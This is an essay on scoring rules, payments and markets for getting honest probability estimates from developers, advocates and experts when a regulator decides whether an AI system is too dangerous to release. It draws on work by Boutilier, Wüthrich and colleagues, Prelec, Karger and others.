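Deterring an advocate requires a different kind of payment. Suppose an advocacy group believes the probability is 2% and would pay $10 million to see the system restricted. The regulator could make the group take the other side of the bet whenever it states 5% or more. To deter the group, the bet would have to be about $333 million. The group would owe only $17 million of that if the system proved safe, and would receive $317 million if the danger occurred. The advocate's penalty is therefore fairly small and very likely to fall due, unlike the developer's enormous but improbable one. The advocate's stake is also harder to measure, because it doesn't appear in anyone's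 accounts.

### Beliefs just above the threshold

A developer that believes the probability is 5.1% gains the same $1 billion from approval but only has to lower its report by a little over a tenth of a percentage point. Deterring this lie would take a bet of $1 trillion, a logarithmic scale of about $96 trillion or a quadratic scale of $1,000 trillion. As the belief gets closer to 5%, the cost of the lie shrinks towards zero while the gain stays at $1 billion, so no finite scale deters everyone.

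The lies that remain profitable are the least harmful ones. If the true probability is 5.1%, the previous section's formula gives a regret from releasing the system of only 0.02 times the cost of a needless restriction, compared with 0.6 times at 8%. A bet of $100 billion would leave lying profitable only for beliefs between 5% and 6%, where the regret is at most 0.2 times that cost. To achieve the same with the quadratic score, the regulator would need a scale of $10 trillion. Halving the range of beliefs for which lying is profitable requires doubling the bet or quadrupling the quadratic scale.

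### Subtracting the stake

The sums are so large because the payment has to overpower the developer's interest in approval. Boutilier (2012), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, proposes cancelling that interest instead. His compensation rule pays the reporter a proper score minus whatever the reporter gains from the decision that the report brings about:

$$\text{payment} = \text{proper score} - \text{reporter's stake in the decision taken}.$$

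In the example, the regulator would charge the developer $1 billion for approval. The developer would then gain nothing from approval, so even a small payment for accuracy would make honesty its best choice, including at 5.1%. Boutilier proves that every payment that makes honesty optimal for a reporter with a known stake has this form, in that it offsets the stake and rewards accuracy.

If the regulator combines the $1 billion charge with a $20 billion bet at 5%, a developer whose release is safe wins $1 billion on the bet, which cancels the charge. If the release is dangerous, the developer loses $19 billion on the bet and still pays the charge. Together, the charge and the bet amount to a $20 billion penalty for a dangerous release, and the developer wants approval exactly when it believes the probability of danger is below 5%.

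Paying for accuracy costs more when people can refuse to take part. If the developer expected approval without reporting anything, the regulator would have to leave the developer as well off as approval would, which could mean paying it $1 billion to accept a restriction. A regulator that approves nothing without a report doesn't have this problem. Boutilier advises decision-makers to consult experts who share their interests, have little at stake, or can be required to answer.

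The regulator also has to know the stake. Boutilier thinks this is often realistic inside a company, where a chief strategist would roughly know what a division head stands to gain from a new product. If the decision-maker knows only a range for each stake, the gain from lying is at most twice the width of the range. It is at most the width itself if the decision-maker estimates every stake at the same relative point in its range, such as the midpoint.

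If the developer's true stake is between $0.9 billion and $1.1 billion, the $20 billion penalty leads to wrong verdicts only for beliefs between 4.5% and 5.5%. With a stake of $1.1 billion, the developer gains by understating any belief up to 5.5%. With a stake of $0.9 billion, it gains by overstating beliefs above 4.5%, because the expected penalty exceeds the value of approval. But if its true stake is $3 billion, it gains by understating any belief up to 15%. Asking the developer about its stake wouldn't help, because it could reduce the penalty by giving a lower figure.

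A regulator could also keep the threshold secret, so the developer wouldn't know how far to lower its report. Boutilier finds that this weakens the incentive to lie but doesn't remove it, because the developer can still guess. A compensation rule doesn't need secrecy. The regulator can announce the score in advance and promise to subtract the developer's stake in whatever decision it takes, without explaining how it will decide.

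A market scoring rule is a form of prediction market in which people take turns revising a single forecast, and each pays the previous person's score. So the organiser normally pays only for the last forecast, however many people take part. But Boutilier finds that when the participants have stakes in the decision, the organiser seems to need a subsidy that grows in proportion to their number.

### When nobody knows the stakes

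In *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, Wüthrich, York and Parkes ask how much distortion remains when the decision-maker doesn't know what each reporter stands to gain. The decision they consider can be an amount, such as how much a city spends on flood barriers, or the probability of saying yes.

A regulator could use such a rule by drawing lots. Suppose it always releases a system at a stated probability of zero, never at 10% or more, and lowers the chance of release steadily in between. The developer still believes the probability is 8% and faces a quadratic score with a scale of $1 trillion. If it lowers its report by half a percentage point, its chance of release rises from 20% to 25%, which is worth $50 million, while its expected score falls by only $25 million. The developer therefore states 7.5%. A larger lie would gain less overall, because the loss in expected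 score grows with the square of the lie.

This calculation works for any reporter with a stake $V$ facing a quadratic score of scale $b$. If the decision changes by $\ell$ for each unit change in the report, the reporter shifts the report by $V\ell/2b$ and the decision by

$$\frac{V\ell^2}{2b}.$$

The slope appears squared because a steeper rule makes people lie more and also makes each lie more effective. The shift can be very small but never zero, because a tiny departure from the truth barely lowers a smooth score.

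Wüthrich and colleagues prove that no cleverer design avoids this. They consider every decision rule and every strictly proper payment that stays within a budget $\beta$. Let $\gamma$ be the largest possible total of the reporters' stakes, ignoring whether each stake favours a higher or a lower decision. Apart from constants, for some beliefs the decision will differ from the intended one by at least

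$$\frac{\gamma}{\beta} \times \text{sensitivity},$$

where the sensitivity measures how strongly the intended decision responds to the reporters' beliefs. (In the exact theorem there is a factor of 1/16, and this simple form holds when the stakes are small.) A finite budget can reduce the distortion but not remove it unless the decision ignores the reports. If the intended decision jumps by an amount $d$ at some point, the distortion there is at least $d/16$ whatever the budget. A verdict that switches from release to restriction at 5% has such a jump, which is why some beliefs just above 5% always tempt the developer to lie.

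Boutilier's paper suggests that when the stakes are unknown, a partly random decision could bring complete honesty if the score were sharp enough near the threshold. The later theorem shows that this can't be guaranteed. Randomizing does reduce the damage, since the developer above raised its chance of release by five percentage points instead of securing certain approval. But the regulator has to accept some bad decisions in return, such as refusing one in ten systems for which it received an honest report of 1%.

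The budget requirement is also harder to meet here than in the example of the bet, because Wüthrich and colleagues don't allow negative payments. The decision-maker can't collect $32 billion from a developer after a disaster, so it would have to offer that money itself to create the same incentive. A developer that honestly stated 8% would then receive about $32 billion.

### Paying most where the report matters

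Wüthrich and colleagues also design a payment that comes close to the best possible. An ordinary quadratic score penalises a two-point error equally at 3% and at 83%, although at 83% the error may not affect the decision. Their adaptive payment spreads half of the incentive evenly over the whole scale and the other half in proportion to how steeply the decision responds at each point.

In the example of drawing lots, changes in the report affect the decision only between zero and 10%. An adaptive payment of the same total size is therefore 5.5 times as sensitive as the ordinary score to errors in that range, and half as sensitive elsewhere. The developer that believes the probability is 8% would lower its report by about 0.09 percentage points instead of 0.5, and its chance of release would rise from 20% to only 20.9%.

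Some decisions change at a constant rate as the report moves within a certain range and don't change outside it. For this decision, the range is zero to 10%. When the stakes are small, adaptive payments keep the distortion for such decisions within a logarithmic factor of the theoretical minimum. But the design requires a decision rule without jumps, so it doesn't cover a verdict that switches from release to restriction at 5%.

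When the decision follows the average of $n$ reports across the whole scale, the adaptive payment is the quadratic score. In one example, a city plans to spend $30 million on flood barriers plus $1 million for each percentage point in the average stated probability of a severe flood. It has $5 million to pay 20 experts. An expert who states 90% receives about $125,000 if the flood comes and $50,000 if it doesn't.

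The distortion in such cases is roughly proportional to $\gamma\ell^2/(\beta n)$. The decision-maker can therefore reduce it by raising the budget, making the decision less responsive, or consulting more people. Consulting more people works best if the newcomers have no stake in the decision. If each has as much to gain as the existing reporters, $\gamma$ grows as fast as $n$ and the distortion does not shrink. For example, adding five employees of the developer would not dilute the developer's influence.

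Dividing the same budget among more people also gives each of them less reason to work on an accurate answer. Clemen (2002), in *Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules*, treats the score as a contract that must reward effort as well as honesty. To set it correctly, the decision-maker needs to know a great deal about what it costs the expert to gather information, which Clemen sees as an argument for employing experts in-house. In the case of AI systems, this advice conflicts with the search for experts who have no stake, since many of the experts already work for the developer.

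### Paying enough to prevent bribes

The conclusion is more hopeful when the experts are neutral and an outsider tries to bribe them. In the bribery model of Wüthrich and colleagues, a construction company that profits from flood barriers can promise each expert a share of whatever the city spends. If the budget for rewarding accuracy is large enough, the company does best to offer no bribe, and the city makes exactly the intended decision.

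This works because the company's bribe is a share of all the spending, including the $30 million that the city would spend anyway. If accuracy payments make the experts hard to sway, a small bribe adds little to the city's spending but still costs the company a share of the total. When the company earns 5% of the spending, an accuracy budget of $100 million divided by the number of experts is enough, which comes to $100 million for one expert, $5 million for 20 and $1 million for 100.

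A cleverer company might pay only for spending above the amount it expected without bribes. If it could predict that amount, some small bribe would always be worthwhile, so the result depends heavily on the form of the bribe.

The theorem also applies poorly to a verdict on whether a system is dangerous, because it requires the decision to be above zero whatever the experts report, as the city's $30 million is, and it excludes sudden jumps. To use it, a regulator worried about a developer bribing its assessors would have to give every system some chance of release, however dangerous everyone said it was. The theorem would better suit a decision about degree, such as how many customers may use a system in its first month, provided the minimum number was acceptable.

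Wüthrich and colleagues illustrate their method with a simulation based on loans in Uganda. They had asked villagers how likely their neighbours were to repay, collected 340 reports, and lent about $80 to each of 79 farmers, of whom 85% repaid in full. That field study did not use adaptive payments, but the simulation used its data to create artificial borrowers and reporters. The simulated lender earned 20% on a repaid loan and lost everything on an unpaid one. A briber, perhaps a friend of the borrower, gained 10% of the loan.

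Lending the full amount to everyone earned the lender an average profit of 2% of that amount. With 500 reporters per borrower and payments large enough to prevent bribes, the best profit rose to 3.75%. With 1,000 reporters it was about 4%, but with ten it was 1.86%, slightly worse than lending without asking anyone. A less responsive rule made ten reporters worthwhile. The simulation assumed honest reports because the theorem guarantees them at that budget, so it tested whether paying for honesty is worthwhile without testing whether real people would be honest. Using 500 reporters for an $80 loan is also impractical.

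### Reporters who dislike risk

The calculations so far assume that reporters care only about their average payment. Most people also dislike risk, and *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion* (Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller, 2012) shows that this pulls their reports towards 50%. Someone who states 2% will probably be paid well, but will do very badly if the danger occurs. Stating a higher probability narrows the gap between the two payments, which disappears at 50%. A cautious person will give up some of the average payment to reduce that risk, even without a stake in the verdict.

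For the logarithmic score and one common model of risk aversion, their formula can be written in odds:

$$\text{stated odds} = (\text{believed odds})^{1/(1+\alpha b)}.$$

Here $\alpha$ measures the person's aversion to risk and $b$ is the scale of the payment. If $\alpha b = 1$, people state the square root of their odds. Someone who believes 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, states odds of 1 to 7, which is 12.5%. The five honest priors in the running example (1%, 2%, 4%, 10% and 20%) become about 9%, 12.5%, 17%, 25% and 33%. All five are now above the 5% threshold, so every rule for combining them leads to restriction.

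A person of ordinary caution could produce these numbers. With a scale of $100,000, $\alpha b = 1$ describes someone who would refuse a coin toss to win $100,000 or lose $50,000. If the regulator cuts the scale to $10,000, the same person's reports come much closer to their beliefs, but an assessor who believes 4% still states 5.3%. In the running example, that exaggeration alone changes the median from release to restriction.

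Raising the scale to $1 million would make that assessor state about 43%. A regulator may therefore need large payments to outweigh a stake but small ones to avoid inflating the stated risk. However, Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show that larger payments worsen the distortion only if people become more cautious in relative terms as the amounts grow. Larger payments reduce the distortion if people become less cautious in relative terms, and have no effect on it if their relative caution stays the same.

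When there are more than two possible outcomes, risk aversion can even reverse which of two assessors appears more pessimistic. Suppose moderate harm is 90% as bad as severe harm. One assessor believes there is a 2% chance of severe harm and no chance of moderate harm, while a more optimistic one believes each has a 1% chance. If both have $\alpha b = 1$, the first states 12.5% for severe harm and the second states 8.4% for each kind. A regulator that accepted these reports would calculate about 28% more expected harm from the more optimistic assessor's report.

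If the regulator knew each person's aversion to risk, it could reverse the formula to recover their belief. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller also offer a way to estimate a group's average belief from how risk attitudes vary in the population. Alternatively, the regulator could pay in lottery tickets, so that a better score gives a better chance of winning a fixed prize. People who maximise expected utility then have no reason to hedge, because only their chance of winning matters. But a lottery based on the quadratic score would not deter the developer that believes 8% unless the prize were worth more than a thousand approvals, because lying would lower its chance of winning by only about a thousandth.

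*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) surveys the research on this problem. It also notes that proper rules can differ greatly in the gains they offer reporters, so a rule that rewards honesty in theory can still give people little reason to be honest.

### Can a payment reward an honest range?

If reporters may state ranges, as under the set-based rules in the previous section, a scoring rule would have to reward someone whose honest answer is "1% to 20%" for saying exactly that. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2012), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, extended the Brier score to reports with separate lower and upper probabilities, and proved that no score consisting of a single number is strictly proper for such reports.

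The difficulty arises when one payment formula has to reward honesty both from people who believe a range of probabilities and from people who believe an exact one. For somebody with a range of 1% to 20%, honesty is clearly best only if stating the range pays at least as well on average as any alternative under every probability in it, including 2%. But for somebody who believes exactly 2%, stating 2% must pay at least as well on average as stating the range. Both conditions can hold only if the two reports pay the same on average when the probability is 2%. The same argument applies to every other probability between 1% and 20%.

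The payment for stating the range is one fixed sum if the danger occurs and another if it doesn't, so the average payment changes in a straight line with the probability. The best average payment for an exact report must follow the same line. A strictly proper score needs a curve there, because the curve lowers the average payment for a false number. Without it, someone who believes 2% can state 10% and expect the same payment. If people may also state a range of zero to 100%, the same argument covers the whole scale, and the payment can't depend on the report.

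In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem against the philosopher Jim Joyce. Joyce holds that beliefs are rational because they are close to the truth, and that a set of probabilities represents belief better than a single number does. They argue that he can't hold both views. The danger for a regulator is that a score can reward false precision, so that an unsure person earns more by sounding certain.

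Singh and colleagues get around the theorem by having the decision-maker choose at random how to use the reporter's range. The reporter states the lower and upper ends of the range. The decision-maker then draws a random weight, uses it to combine the two ends into one probability, and acts on that probability. The decision-maker pays the reporter a fixed fee plus a share of the benefit from the decision. The reporter knows how likely each weight is but not which one will be drawn.

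If the weight were always one half, the range from 1% to 20% would be equivalent to an exact report of 10.5%, and the reporter would have no reason to prefer either. When the weight can take any value, the lower end matters more in some draws and the upper end in others, so misstating either end leads to a worse decision in some of them. The reporter also evaluates their own range with the weight that the decision-maker draws, which determines which probability in the range they use to compare payments.

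The method works only if different probabilities lead to different decisions. A regulator setting a safety budget might meet this condition, but one that can only restrict or release would not. Ranges of 1% to 4% and 2% to 3% both lead to release at every weight, so the payment can't distinguish them.

Drawing the weight at random also makes the verdict random when the range crosses the threshold. If every weight is equally likely, an honest range of 1% to 20% leads to release 21% of the time. Singh and colleagues assume that the reporter has no outside interest in the result. A developer with $1 billion at stake could raise its chance of release to 80% by stating a range of 1% to 6% instead. That increase would be worth about $590 million to the developer, so its share of the benefit from good decisions would have to be large enough to outweigh that gain.

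## How can a prior be scored when the outcome may never be seen?

The payments in the previous section all depend on the regulator eventually learning whether the system was dangerous. But if the regulator restricts the system, nobody sees what a release would have done. The harm may also take decades to appear. Even when the outcome is known, one case is weak evidence about a small probability, because people with priors of 1% and 10% would both have expected the system to prove safe. After a catastrophe, there may be nobody left to make or receive the payments.

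### When restriction hides the outcome

Suppose a regulator asks one assessor with no stake in the verdict for a prior. The regulator restricts the system if the stated prior is 5% or more, and uses the quadratic score with a scale of $100. It still has to decide what to pay after a restriction. The table compares four payment options for an assessor who believes the probability is 8%. Stating 8% leads to restriction, and stating 4.9% leads to release.

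| What the assessor gets after a restriction | Average result of stating 8% | Average result of stating 4.9% |
|---|---|---|
| The usual penalty, as if the system had proved safe | −$0.64 | −$7.46 |
| No penalty | $0 | −$7.46 |
| Nothing, while a release earns $100 minus the penalty | $0 | $92.54 |
| A flat $95.25, while a release earns $100 minus the penalty | $95.25 | $92.54 |

Under the first option, the assessor would do even better by stating exactly 5%, which costs only $0.25. The same is true of anyone who puts the probability above about 0.25%, so each of the five reporters in the running example would state 5% if asked alone. The second option also favours restriction, while the third makes everybody want a release. The second and third options differ only by a constant $100, which would not matter if the regulator always saw the outcome.

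The last option works because someone who believes the probability is 5% expects $95.25 from a release, the same as the flat payment for a restriction. A release therefore pays better for anyone whose belief is below 5%, and a restriction pays better for anyone whose belief is above it. But the flat payment is the same for a stated 8% as for a stated 60%, so the regulator learns only that the assessor's belief is at least 5%.

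Othman and Sandholm first analysed this problem in 2010, for a decision-maker who always picks the action with the best forecast. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, then described every payment that makes honesty optimal for a single expert under any decision rule. If the rule involves no randomness, no payment can strictly reward honesty about an action the decision-maker doesn't take.

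Scoring can also distort advice when an expert both recommends an action and forecasts its results. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example in which the best action has several equally likely outcomes and a bad action has one certain outcome. With four equally likely outcomes, an expert rewarded by the Brier score gets 1 for recommending the bad action and 1/4 for recommending the best one. Rewarding accuracy therefore encourages experts to recommend the action whose outcome is easiest to predict, which in decisions about an AI system will often be to restrict it.

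Their solution is to give or sell the expert shares in the decision-maker's results. In the running example, releasing a safe system is 1 unit better than restricting it, and releasing a dangerous one is 19 units worse. An expert with a share in that difference expects $1-20p$ from a release and nothing from a restriction, so they want a release only when $p$ is below 5%. If the regulator offers shares at a range of prices, the expert buys until the price reaches what they think a share is worth, which reveals $p$ for the systems the regulator releases. With several experts, the regulator must not let any of them sell shares short, because an expert who profits from bad results would want the regulator to decide badly.

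### Steering the choice, and deciding partly by lot

With several experts, a market scoring rule pays each one for improving on the forecast before theirs. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives an example of how this can go wrong. A manager will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The current forecasts are 60% for A and 80% for B, but an expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If the expert reports those figures, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing because the forecast for B has not improved. If the expert reports 70% for A but pushes B's forecast below that, the manager hires A, and the expert is paid for improving A's forecast.

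The same thing can happen with a verdict of danger. Suppose the current forecast is 10%, an expert believes 7%, and the regulator scores forecasts only for systems it releases. An honest revision to 7% leaves the system restricted and earns the expert nothing. A revision to 4.9% gets the system released and, under a quadratic scoring rule scaled to $1 million, earns $459 on average, because 4.9% is closer than 10% to the expert's 7%. So even an expert who doesn't care about the verdict has a reason to get a system released that, by their own estimate, should stay restricted.

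Chen and colleagues prove that a market can strictly reward honesty only if the decision-maker takes every action with nonzero probability. The decision-maker then divides each score by the probability of the action taken. If a system has a 1% chance of release, the regulator pays the expert 100 times the usual score when the random draw selects release, and nothing otherwise. The average payment equals the usual score whatever the chance of release, so the expert gains nothing by changing that chance.

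Under this repair, a $10,000 reward becomes a one-in-a-hundred chance of $1 million, and the regulator's largest possible loss grows without limit as the chance of release approaches zero. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that would pass this risk to a third party.

Insurance can't remove the other risk, that the regulator sometimes has to release a system it considers dangerous. If each of 100 such systems has a 1% chance of release, there is a 63% chance that at least one will be released. For a system with a 20% probability of danger, the lottery raises the expected loss by only 0.03 times the loss from a needless restriction. But if the danger is a catastrophe, a regulator could hardly defend releasing the system by lottery. A limited trial would be safer, although it would show only how the system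 behaves under the trial's restrictions.

Random release also does not offset an expert's stake in the decision. Chen and Kash, like Chen and colleagues, assume that experts care about the decision only because it affects their payment. If a developer would gain $1 billion from a system's release, a false report that raises the chance of release from 1% to 99% is worth $980 million to the developer on average.

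The report can affect the outcome in other ways too. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models forecasts that make themselves partly true, as might happen if a reputation for danger attracted people who wanted to misuse a system. If the true probability moves a tenth of the way towards the forecast, an expert who believes 8% does best under the quadratic score by stating 2.75%, because the lower forecast makes the system safer and the outcome easier to predict. Chan instead proposes a fixed fee with audits that are more likely to catch larger lies, but acknowledges that this assumes the auditor can tell a false forecast from an honest one.

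### Scoring what happens sooner

When the harm may be decades away, a regulator can ask for forecasts of an event whose outcome will be known sooner. Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of a serious incident within a year is 50% for a dangerous system and 5% for a safe one. Someone whose prior that the system is dangerous is $p$ should then forecast an incident with probability $0.05 + 0.45p$. The developer, whose prior is 2%, would state 5.9%, and the advocate, whose prior is 20%, would state 14%. The regulator can score these forecasts after a year, and in the meantime it can calculate the priors from them.

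People don't have to share a prior to use this method, but they do have to agree on how the indicator relates to the danger, because a small disagreement can greatly change the prior that a forecast implies. If the developer thinks a safe system has a 4% chance of an incident, a forecast of 5.9% implies a prior of about 4%, twice as high as before. Someone who fears that a dangerous system would behave well until it was in wide use might put the chance of an early incident at 5% whether or not the system is dangerous, and then nobody could infer their prior from the forecast.

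Early indicators can expose bad forecasts quickly. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025, surveys experts about AI roughly once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert thought AI would score 75% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by 2030. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more on its three easier tiers. If an AI system scored above 90% on those tiers well before 2030, most of the panel's forecasts would already be too low.

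Such a result would count against the experts' forecasts of capability, but it wouldn't settle who is right about danger. A developer who expected fast progress and sincerely saw little risk in it would have an excellent record. Scores on the near-term questions in the 2022 tournament likewise didn't distinguish the specialists from the less worried superforecasters. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) says proxies for such long-run outcomes are hard to find, and proposes also scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's forecasts.

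### Judging a record

A regulator could also score each assessor over many cases. If an assessor believes the probability is 8% for each of a long series of systems but always states 4.9%, the false reports will score worse on average than honest ones would. But chance can obscure this difference. If the cases are independent and their outcomes are known, it would take about 1,200 systems for the expected gap between honest and false reports to reach two standard deviations.

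Since nobody has 1,200 comparable systems, the record would have to come from questions on other subjects. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) defines forecasting skill as consistently strong performance relative to others over many questions, which reduces the role of luck. This skill seems to last. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US government tournament, and Murphy and colleagues cite research showing that they stayed accurate over several years.

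A good record shows that someone can forecast well, but not that they will be honest when they have a stake in the answer. They could answer a hundred neutral questions truthfully and lie on the one that decided their employer's revenue, and if that question never resolved, the lie would not damage their record.

The way organisers reward forecasters can also encourage exaggeration. Witkowski et al. (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, note that honesty is optimal when forecasters receive their proper scores as payment. This changes when only the best score wins a prize. If ten assessors all believe 4% and nine of them say so, the tenth can state zero and win whenever the system is safe, which all ten think is 96% likely. Prizes for relative accuracy are common. The Social Science Prediction Platform, for example, offers $300 to panel members who complete 12 months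 and finish in the top half for accuracy (*About the Forecasting Panel*). Basing a prize on many questions makes extreme answers riskier, but it doesn't fully restore the incentive for honesty that a proper score provides.

### When nobody may be left to pay

The bet at 5% pays a developer a small sum if the system is safe and costs it a large one if the system is dangerous. If the danger is human extinction, nobody will collect the large sum. A developer that cared only about money would therefore accept the bet however dangerous it believed the system to be.

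A bet can solve part of this problem if the sceptic pays in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to return $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. This arrangement lets the person who expects disaster spend the money before it would happen.

Such a bet is also a loan, so it is a poor measure of small probabilities. If money earned no interest, these terms would be fair at a 50% chance of doom. At 5% interest after inflation, $100 grows to about $189 in 13 years, so the terms would be fair at about a 6% chance. To distinguish a prior of 2% from one of 4%, a regulator would need to know very precisely how each person values money now against money later. It would also have to trust the worried party to repay.

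### Scoring answers against other answers

A different approach is to do without the outcome and score people against each other. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which asks two questions. One is the person's own answer, such as whether a system is dangerous enough to restrict. The other is what share of people will give each answer. Part of the payment rewards accurate predictions of those shares, and the rest depends on the person's own answer:

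$$\text{score for an answer} = \ln\frac{\text{actual share giving it}}{\text{average predicted share}}$$

An answer scores above zero when it is more common than the group predicted, with the predictions averaged geometrically. Suppose 30% of a large group answer "restrict" and the average prediction for that share was 20%. Those who said "restrict" score $\ln(0.30/0.20)$, or about 0.41. If the average prediction for "release" was 80%, the 70% who chose it score about −0.13.

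Scoring an answer by how much more common it is than people predicted rewards honesty if people treat their own opinion as evidence about everybody else's. Someone who has seen signs of danger will think it likelier that others have seen them too, and will expect the group to underestimate how many have. The argument needs a common prior, so that people differ only in what they have seen. *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) explains that participants must share a belief about how each of them gets their private information. In disputes about AI, however, people disagree about the prior itself. If the advocates and developers already know how many people are on each side, everyone predicts the shares correctly and every answer scores zero.

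Most evidence for the truth serum comes from surveys in which people know the true answer about themselves. In 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec reported on a survey of more than 2,000 academic psychologists about doubtful research practices. The researchers told one group that a donation to charity would depend on how highly the method scored their answers for truthfulness. In that group 1.7% admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. The experiment shows that such a promise can bring out embarrassing facts, but the respondents weren't trying to influence a billion-dollar decision.

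Peer prediction also uses other people's reports, but it scores each report as a forecast of another person's. Suppose a regulator gives a system a 4% prior probability of being dangerous, and two assessors each run a separate test on it that is right five times in six. If one assessor gets a warning, the probability that the other does too is 28.2%. If the first gets an all-clear, the probability that the other gets a warning is 17.2%. The regulator therefore treats a reported warning as a 28.2% forecast that the other assessor will report a warning, and a reported all-clear as a 17.2% forecast of the same event. It then uses the quadratic score to compare the forecast with what the other assessor reports.

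An assessor who shares the 4% prior does best by reporting truthfully, provided the other assessor does too. In the same role, the developer with the 1% prior would see a warning and put the chance of a second one at 19.9%. That is closer to 17.2% than to 28.2%, so the developer expects to earn more by reporting an all-clear. The payment is meant to reward honesty, but it gives the developer a reason to conceal a warning merely because their prior differs from the official one.

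In 2012, Witkowski and Parkes removed the need for a common prior by asking for a forecast both before and after the observation. The developer whose prior is 1% would put the chance that the other assessor gets a warning at 17.3% before the test, then raise it to 19.9% after a warning or lower it to 16.8% after an all-clear. The regulator infers the test result from the direction of the change, which is the same for any prior strictly between 0% and 100%. As Faltings and colleagues point out, this requires a clear separation between the periods before and after the observation. A developer that has tested its own system for months before the regulator asks can no longer give a forecast from before the observation.

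The method is also better at revealing test results than priors. If everybody agrees how reliable the test is, the forecast before the test reveals a developer's prior, but it depends only weakly on that prior. A developer who understates a 2% prior as 0.2% changes the forecast from 18% to 16.8%. Under the quadratic score, the scale would have to be about $7 trillion for this lie to cost $1 billion.

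Even when honest reporting is an equilibrium, people may not choose it, because peer prediction has other equilibria too. If everyone always reports an all-clear, the reports match perfectly and contain no information. In 2014 Xi Alice Gao and colleagues tested a peer-prediction payment in a repeated online game, and many players learned to coordinate on uninformative answers. Most players reported truthfully when their pay did not depend on each other's reports. Developers who all wanted the same verdict would have a further reason to coordinate.

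### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a simpler method, which divides forecasters with good records into two groups and pays each person more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. If forecasters expect the other group to work hard and report its best guesses, their own best guess at the truth is also their best guess at that median.

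An experiment tested reciprocal scoring with 1,284 people recruited online in June 2021, who forecast ten quantities such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices about four weeks ahead. One group could win $100 prizes for accuracy measured against the outcomes. A second group, scored reciprocally, could win the same prizes for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A third group took part in a lottery that ignored accuracy. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, reciprocal scoring did about as well as scoring the outcomes (medians of −0.52 and −0.53) and clearly better than the lottery (−0.34). On a second measure, which used people's full range of estimates, it did slightly worse than scoring the outcomes (−0.51 against −0.61).

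In a second study, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how American policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The teams' estimates converged, and Karger and colleagues argue that the resulting recommendations look sound in hindsight.

None of the participants had a reason to want a particular answer, and people have little reason to expect others to be systematically wrong about the weather. Karger and colleagues assume that forecasters who make a serious effort expect one another to reach the same answer, which they call a common prior. That assumption fails for AI danger. If the five reporters in the running example expected another panel to have the same median as their own, they would all state 4%. The advocate would still believe 20%, but the regulator would see a consensus that doesn't exist.

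Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using what only they know. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information, and calculate that if each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding some fact, there is only about a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. A team that size may well find an article in an obscure language, but it may have no chance of finding a confidential test result inside a company, so an employee who had seen the result would earn more by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues also suggest keeping membership anonymous and using more than two teams, to prevent friends on opposite teams from coordinating their answers, but in a field as small as AI safety people may guess who else is taking part.

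### How AI forecasting panels pay their members

The 2022 tournament on existential risk used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. Participants gave their own beliefs and also predicted what the others would say. They could earn money for predicting each other well, but nothing tested the beliefs themselves.

LEAP relies mainly on flat fees. Its 339 experts receive $2,000 for a year of surveys, or about $167 per survey, and its 60 superforecasters receive half as much. Murphy and colleagues report that the panel also awards prizes for accuracy and for the best written explanations, and that it keeps the criteria for explanations secret so that participants cannot tailor their answers to them. A flat fee gives participants no reason to lie, but it also does nothing to offset an outside stake in the answers, and some members work for leading AI companies.

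LEAP scores some forecasts against real outcomes and others against its own later surveys. One question of the second kind concerned whether AI progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. LEAP reported the average expert's answer for rapid progress as a 23% chance. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected that the survey had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, which is not a probability. The post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that even an ideal reasoner would give a different answer if asked for the probability of each scenario. LEAP's organisers changed the report's wording but maintained that its main findings were unaffected.

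When a danger is rare, someone's forecast of a panel's verdict could be very different from their prior. Suppose they believe there is a 2% chance that a system is dangerous. They expect 70% of a future panel to call it dangerous if it is, and 10% if it isn't. Their honest forecast of the panel's share is then 11.2%, most of which comes from panellists they expect to call a safe system dangerous. A regulator that read this number as a prior would restrict the system.

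### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade a contract that pays, say, $1 if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. Traders don't need a common prior and can profit from disagreeing. But the contract has to pay out eventually. A contract that pays $1 after human extinction is worth nothing to its owner, so its price would be close to zero even if every trader believed the probability was 20%.

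For lesser dangers, the main worry is manipulation. In a reassuring 2006 laboratory experiment by Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter, some traders had an incentive to push the price in one direction, but prices stayed as accurate as before because the other traders compensated.

However, Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi found in *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025) that the effects of manipulation can last at least 60 days. They made random trades that shifted prices in 817 markets on Manifold, a site that uses play money, and tracked the prices hourly. The effects faded only somewhat over that period. Markets with more traders, more trading, or an outside source of probabilities were harder to manipulate. Real money might bring prices back faster, but it would also attract people with larger stakes. A market on one company's unreleased system would probably have few informed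 traders and no outside source of probabilities.

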